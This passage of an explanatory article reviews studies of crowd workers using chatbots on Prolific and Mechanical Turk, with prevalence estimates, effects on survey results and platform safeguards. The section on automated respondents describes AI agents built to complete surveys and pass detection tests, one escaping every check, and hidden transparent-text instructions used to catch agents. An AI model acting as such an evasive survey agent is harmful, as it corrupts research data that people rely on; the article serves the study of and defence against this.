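of the human level. If the next chatbot learns from that dataset and again produces answers with half the variance of its training data, and so on, the variance settles near 79%. The "half" is arbitrary, but in this example most of the loss happens in the first round, and the fresh human answers stop it from going much further.

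Buyers of crowd work can lose variety in their data even if nobody trains a model on it. But finding that crowd workers' summaries have become more alike does not show that models are collapsing. Testing that would require training successive models on ordinary crowd work and comparing them with models trained on the answers of closely supervised people. No such experiment appears to have been published.

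## How far do the findings undermine social science done online?

Someone who buys a summary can judge its quality by reading it, but a psychologist who pays 500 people to describe a memory or rate a policy has nothing to check the answers against, because those answers are the subject of the study. If a chatbot wrote some of them, the study has partly measured a chatbot, even if the answers look sensible.

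Good answers can be a sign that a participant used a chatbot. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* that participants who appeared to have outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a gap that large would put the typical outsourcer ahead of about 93% of the other participants. Researchers have long treated careful, coherent answers as good data, but Lin (2026) says in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that this rule is no longer reliable.

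The EPFL group used attitudes to climate change as its example. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* cites research in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions leaned towards the opinions of liberal, wealthy people and towards protecting the environment. If some respondents use a chatbot to answer a climate survey, the survey could therefore overstate public concern. An experiment testing whether a message makes people more worried about the climate could understate the message's effect, because if a chatbot already answers near the top of the scale, its answers cannot rise much further.

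The group proposed two tests for a study, which were whether its data must represent people and whether variety among those people matters. A researcher who pays workers to count mentions of floods in newspapers can answer no to both, and a chatbot may do the job well. Measuring average concern about floods requires answers from real people. Finding out why a minority rejects climate policy requires real people too, including those who give unusual answers. A researcher can use the tests to judge how much harm a chatbot's answer would do to a study, but not to estimate how many such answers to expect.

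### Why workers use chatbots

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about 800 Prolific workers whether they used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. They promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's eligibility for later studies. According to Stanford's business school, about two-thirds said they never did, a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did very frequently. The most common reason for using them was needing help to express their thoughts. Many of those who never used a chatbot mentioned authenticity.

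A worker who has an opinion but struggles to write it down may see a chatbot as a way to give a better answer. This does little harm if the researcher only wants to know whether the worker supports a policy, but it does more if the wording is part of the data. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared text from language models with answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, and found the models' answers more alike and more positive, particularly in descriptions of social groups. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a hostile remark may end up submitting a milder opinion.

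### Estimates for other tasks and platforms

A third of workers in that survey admitted having ever used a model to answer an open-ended question. The EPFL group's estimate is similar but covers use on only one task, so the two figures measure different things.

Two later studies tracked what people did in their browsers. Asher and colleagues flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer, then compared the keystrokes with the final text by hand. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy on two platforms. They flagged participants who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who said they had used AI.

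| Study | Task | Platform | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Any open-ended survey question | Prolific | Self-report | About a third of workers, ever |
| Asher and colleagues | Written answers in three studies, May–July 2025 | Prolific | Keystrokes | About 9% of 928 participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Five-minute drone survey, July–August 2025 | Prolific | Copying, pasting and self-report | 8% of 50 participants |
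| Xu and Malkin | The same survey | Mechanical Turk | The same | 83.7% of 49 participants |

The 9% remained even though the researchers had tried to deter chatbot use, but it may include people who got help from another person. Flagged participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with someone else in the study. Xu and Malkin's 8% is only four people, all of whom denied using AI, as did every other Prolific participant in the study. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a separate group of 50 whom they had asked not to use AI, although a drop from four to none in groups this small could be chance.

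The startling Mechanical Turk figure may not describe 41 independent people. About 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so a few operators may have run many accounts. Mechanical Turk also had a reputation for bad data long before chatbots, and many academic researchers had already switched to other platforms.

Xu and Malkin also found that the 46 flagged participants gave different answers from the other 153. They were less likely to want drone operators to delete their data (11.1% against 29.6%) and more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms. Sixteen of them named a scientist, often Alan Turing, when asked whom they would like to have dinner with, while only one of the others did. A privacy researcher who kept these answers would get a distorted picture of what people want. But 41 of the flagged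 participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the others from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. Flagged participants also did worse on a reading question that current chatbots answer correctly, which suggests that some of them used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest.

### One percent of submissions

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had better evidence than any of these studies because they could read what workers had typed into ChatGPT. Their sample was 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study, and later uploaded their Prolific records. The researchers matched the chats to the Prolific records by time. Whenever a worker had messaged ChatGPT during a Prolific task, they used a language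 model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any of what the participant was supposed to provide. Polishing an answer whose substance the worker had already written did not count. On a random sample of 100 of these tasks, the model's classifications matched the lead author's 88% of the time.

The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of the submissions, or 1.00% (confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The rate did not detectably rise over that period, even as chatbots became far better and more popular.

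Yet 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. They averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and over that many, even someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance of using ChatGPT on each submission would have an 83% chance of using it at least once. The top 5% of users, 21 workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each, while the others averaged fewer than seven. Even in assisted submissions, people often asked for help with only part of the task, and 40% of these submissions contained a single exchange.

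The EPFL group had predicted that workers would use chatbots for more than writing, and the records support this prediction. Of the assisted submissions, 52.6% included choices, ratings or exact answers. More than half involved something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or preference, where a chatbot's answer is least useful to a social scientist.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, whom they had not selected for using AI. Asked directly, 11.3% said they had used it to help with a study. Other workers saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody had to admit to using AI. Some lists included a statement about using it, and the difference in average count between lists with and without that statement put the share at 14.2%, not significantly higher than the direct answer. Both figures look low, because about 63% of the surveyed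 workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68.4% of those had used it on a study, the share would be at least 43%. The workers who donated their histories may have been more experienced than the rest, but some of those surveyed had probably forgotten a brief exchange or preferred not to count it.

The 1% figure has its own limits. It comes from one platform with a good reputation for data quality. It covers only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and it would miss any conversations they had deleted. The total includes tasks that workers abandoned or were screened out of, which lowers the rate somewhat. On the other hand, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised it.

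These problems could hardly hide a rate of one in three. Only 1.76% of the submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message, including messages unrelated to the task. Even if counting other chatbots doubled that figure, and every message had helped with the task, the total would be about 3.5%.

Sehgal and colleagues call their result "compatible" with EPFL's estimate of about a third. EPFL's figure is for a single task that suits chatbots, while the later study counted everything the workers did. If workers used a chatbot for 35% of tasks like EPFL's and never for anything else, such tasks would need to make up only 2.9% of submissions to produce an overall rate of 1%. Actual use was more spread out, so either such tasks were rarer or workers used ChatGPT for fewer of them. Some of the gap may also come from polishing, which EPFL's detector could flag and Sehgal and colleagues left out. Calculating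 the rate for summarizing tasks alone in the same records would test the compatibility more directly.

### Automated respondents

In all these cases a person took part in the study and may have asked a chatbot for help. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from full delegation, in which an AI agent completes the survey by itself. They also describe a less obvious problem they call spillover, in which people behave differently because they suspect a chatbot is involved. For example, a participant in a trust game may be less generous to a human partner they suspect is a machine.

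The argument over full delegation began with Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who in 2025 built an AI agent that could complete surveys and pass the usual quality checks. In his abstract, which appears in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he describes a "potentially existential threat" to online surveys and rejects the assumption that a coherent response comes from a human. He did not show how many such agents were completing surveys.

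Van der Stigchel and colleagues then extended the warning to behavioural experiments, in which participants react to a series of images or sounds. They suggested that bots might already have entered one of their own Prolific datasets, because its response times showed odd patterns. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with a similar experiment done offline, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accept that the patterns did not establish that bots were present. They stand by their warning and provide videos of bots completing three typical experiments from written prompts alone.

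Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered the first of those letters with an audit of one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. In the title, they called contamination "real and substantial". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that such an audit measures people who get help from a chatbot, while Westwood's original paper was about agents. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that he and Frederick reported a rate without first applying routine quality checks. PNAS, which had published the exchange, rejected their letter in May 2026.

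David Rothschild of Microsoft and Andrew Gordon of Prolific co-wrote both the letter and EPFL's earlier Prolific study. Estimating that a third of workers used a chatbot for one task is consistent with doubting that agents are overrunning surveys. But the letter cites the earlier study as evidence that methods for detecting and reducing chatbot help are "well established", which is generous, because the strictest measures in that study cut estimated use by less than half.

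Gordon is a Prolific employee, Rothschild once advised the company, and Prolific's business depends on buyers believing that its participants are human. In Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon wrote that the threat had been "blown significantly out of proportion". He also led a Prolific-funded study of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of them as probably not human, compared with 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk responses were so poor that Gordon suspects they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that outsiders could not verify the result without access to the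 tool. His objection is fair, but much the same one applies to Westwood himself, because he withheld his own code.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), a team from five universities, have since provided a more independent check in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five. On Mechanical Turk, which the team reached through another company, 41% did, and the rates for five other sources fell in between. The in-person group's failure rate was 2.4%, not significantly different from Prolific's. Some online failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers, rather than from AI agents.

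An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection every time, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Nobody would use it to make money from surveys at that price, but someone who wanted to skew a political poll might still pay, and running AI models keeps getting cheaper.

Gordon and Westwood therefore disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Agents can complete surveys, but few seem to be doing so on Prolific in 2026. It is harder to say how long that will last, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

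### When a small share matters

Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations of what chatbot help could do to a result. In one, from Asher and colleagues, AI assistance among 10% of participants reduces the effect of an experimental treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. That is what would happen if the treatment had no effect on chatbot answers:

observed effect = (1 − assisted share) × true effect = 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36.

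To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the slightly smaller effect, a study would need about 121 people in each group instead of 98. With assistance at 1%, it would need about 100.

The other simulation, from Westwood and Frederick, has AI assistance at 4.4% inflating an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. If chatbot answers simply replace human ones, then

shift = assisted share × (chatbots' share − people's share).

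For an estimate to shift by 2.3 points, chatbots would have to choose an answer 52 percentage points more often than people do. That could happen on a question where chatbots nearly always give the same reply, but not on most questions. At an assistance rate of 1%, the same gap would move the estimate by half a point.

Survey data on rare experiences are more vulnerable to chatbot answers. Suppose 2% of people have flown a drone, and a survey of 1,000 includes ten chatbot users who all claim to have done so. The survey will count about 20 real drone pilots and ten false ones. The overall estimate rises only from 2% to 3%, which may seem minor, but a third of the reported pilots are false, and any analysis of their opinions will be badly wrong. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the flagged participants were more likely to say they had operated a drone.

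Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, so some studies will have much more of it than others, although the average is 1%.

### Safeguards and their gaps

Researchers rarely catch chatbot help, or at least rarely penalize it. In the linked records, they approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. In 60 cases the study's instructions clearly prohibited AI, and the workers got paid every time. These payments give workers little reason to stop using chatbots, but they don't prove that the answers ended up in the results, because researchers can pay someone and then discard the data. Xu and Malkin, for example, paid everyone they suspected.

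Prolific introduced a check for chatbot help in May 2025. It looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, but Prolific offers it only for free-text questions. Roughly two in five of the assisted submissions in the linked records had no help on free-text questions, so this check would have missed them.

Prolific reports that the check has a precision of 98.7%, meaning that nearly everyone it flagged in testing had used AI, and that it wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants. But precision falls when AI use is less common. If ten people in 1,000 use a chatbot and the check catches them all, it will also flag about six of the 990 who did not, giving a precision of 63%. At the 9% that Asher and colleagues found, it would be about 94%. A researcher who rejects everyone flagged in a study where chatbot use is rare could refuse payment to a fair number of honest workers.

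Prolific launched a separate check for AI agents in February 2026. Its *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises researchers double their money back in credit for any submission that this check flags. The guarantee does not cover participants who get help from chatbots, or agents that the researcher suspects but the check misses.

Researchers can add defences, though most have a weakness. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, they got useless replies in 29.4% of cases, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Some participants seem to have switched off the survey's tracking code and pasted anyway. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had some success with instructions in transparent text, which agents can read but people cannot see. They advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can design an agent to get past them. Rilla and colleagues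 suggest live video sessions as the most secure option, but these take far more staff time and give up much of the speed and low cost that drew researchers online.

Because so few workers account for most of the assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers across many studies as well as checking individual answers. Platforms are better placed to do this than researchers, who usually see each worker only once. Without the 21 heaviest users, the assisted share in Sehgal and colleagues' data would have been 0.40% instead of 1.00%, but to achieve that reduction, a platform would have to identify such people before they had taken part in hundreds of studies.
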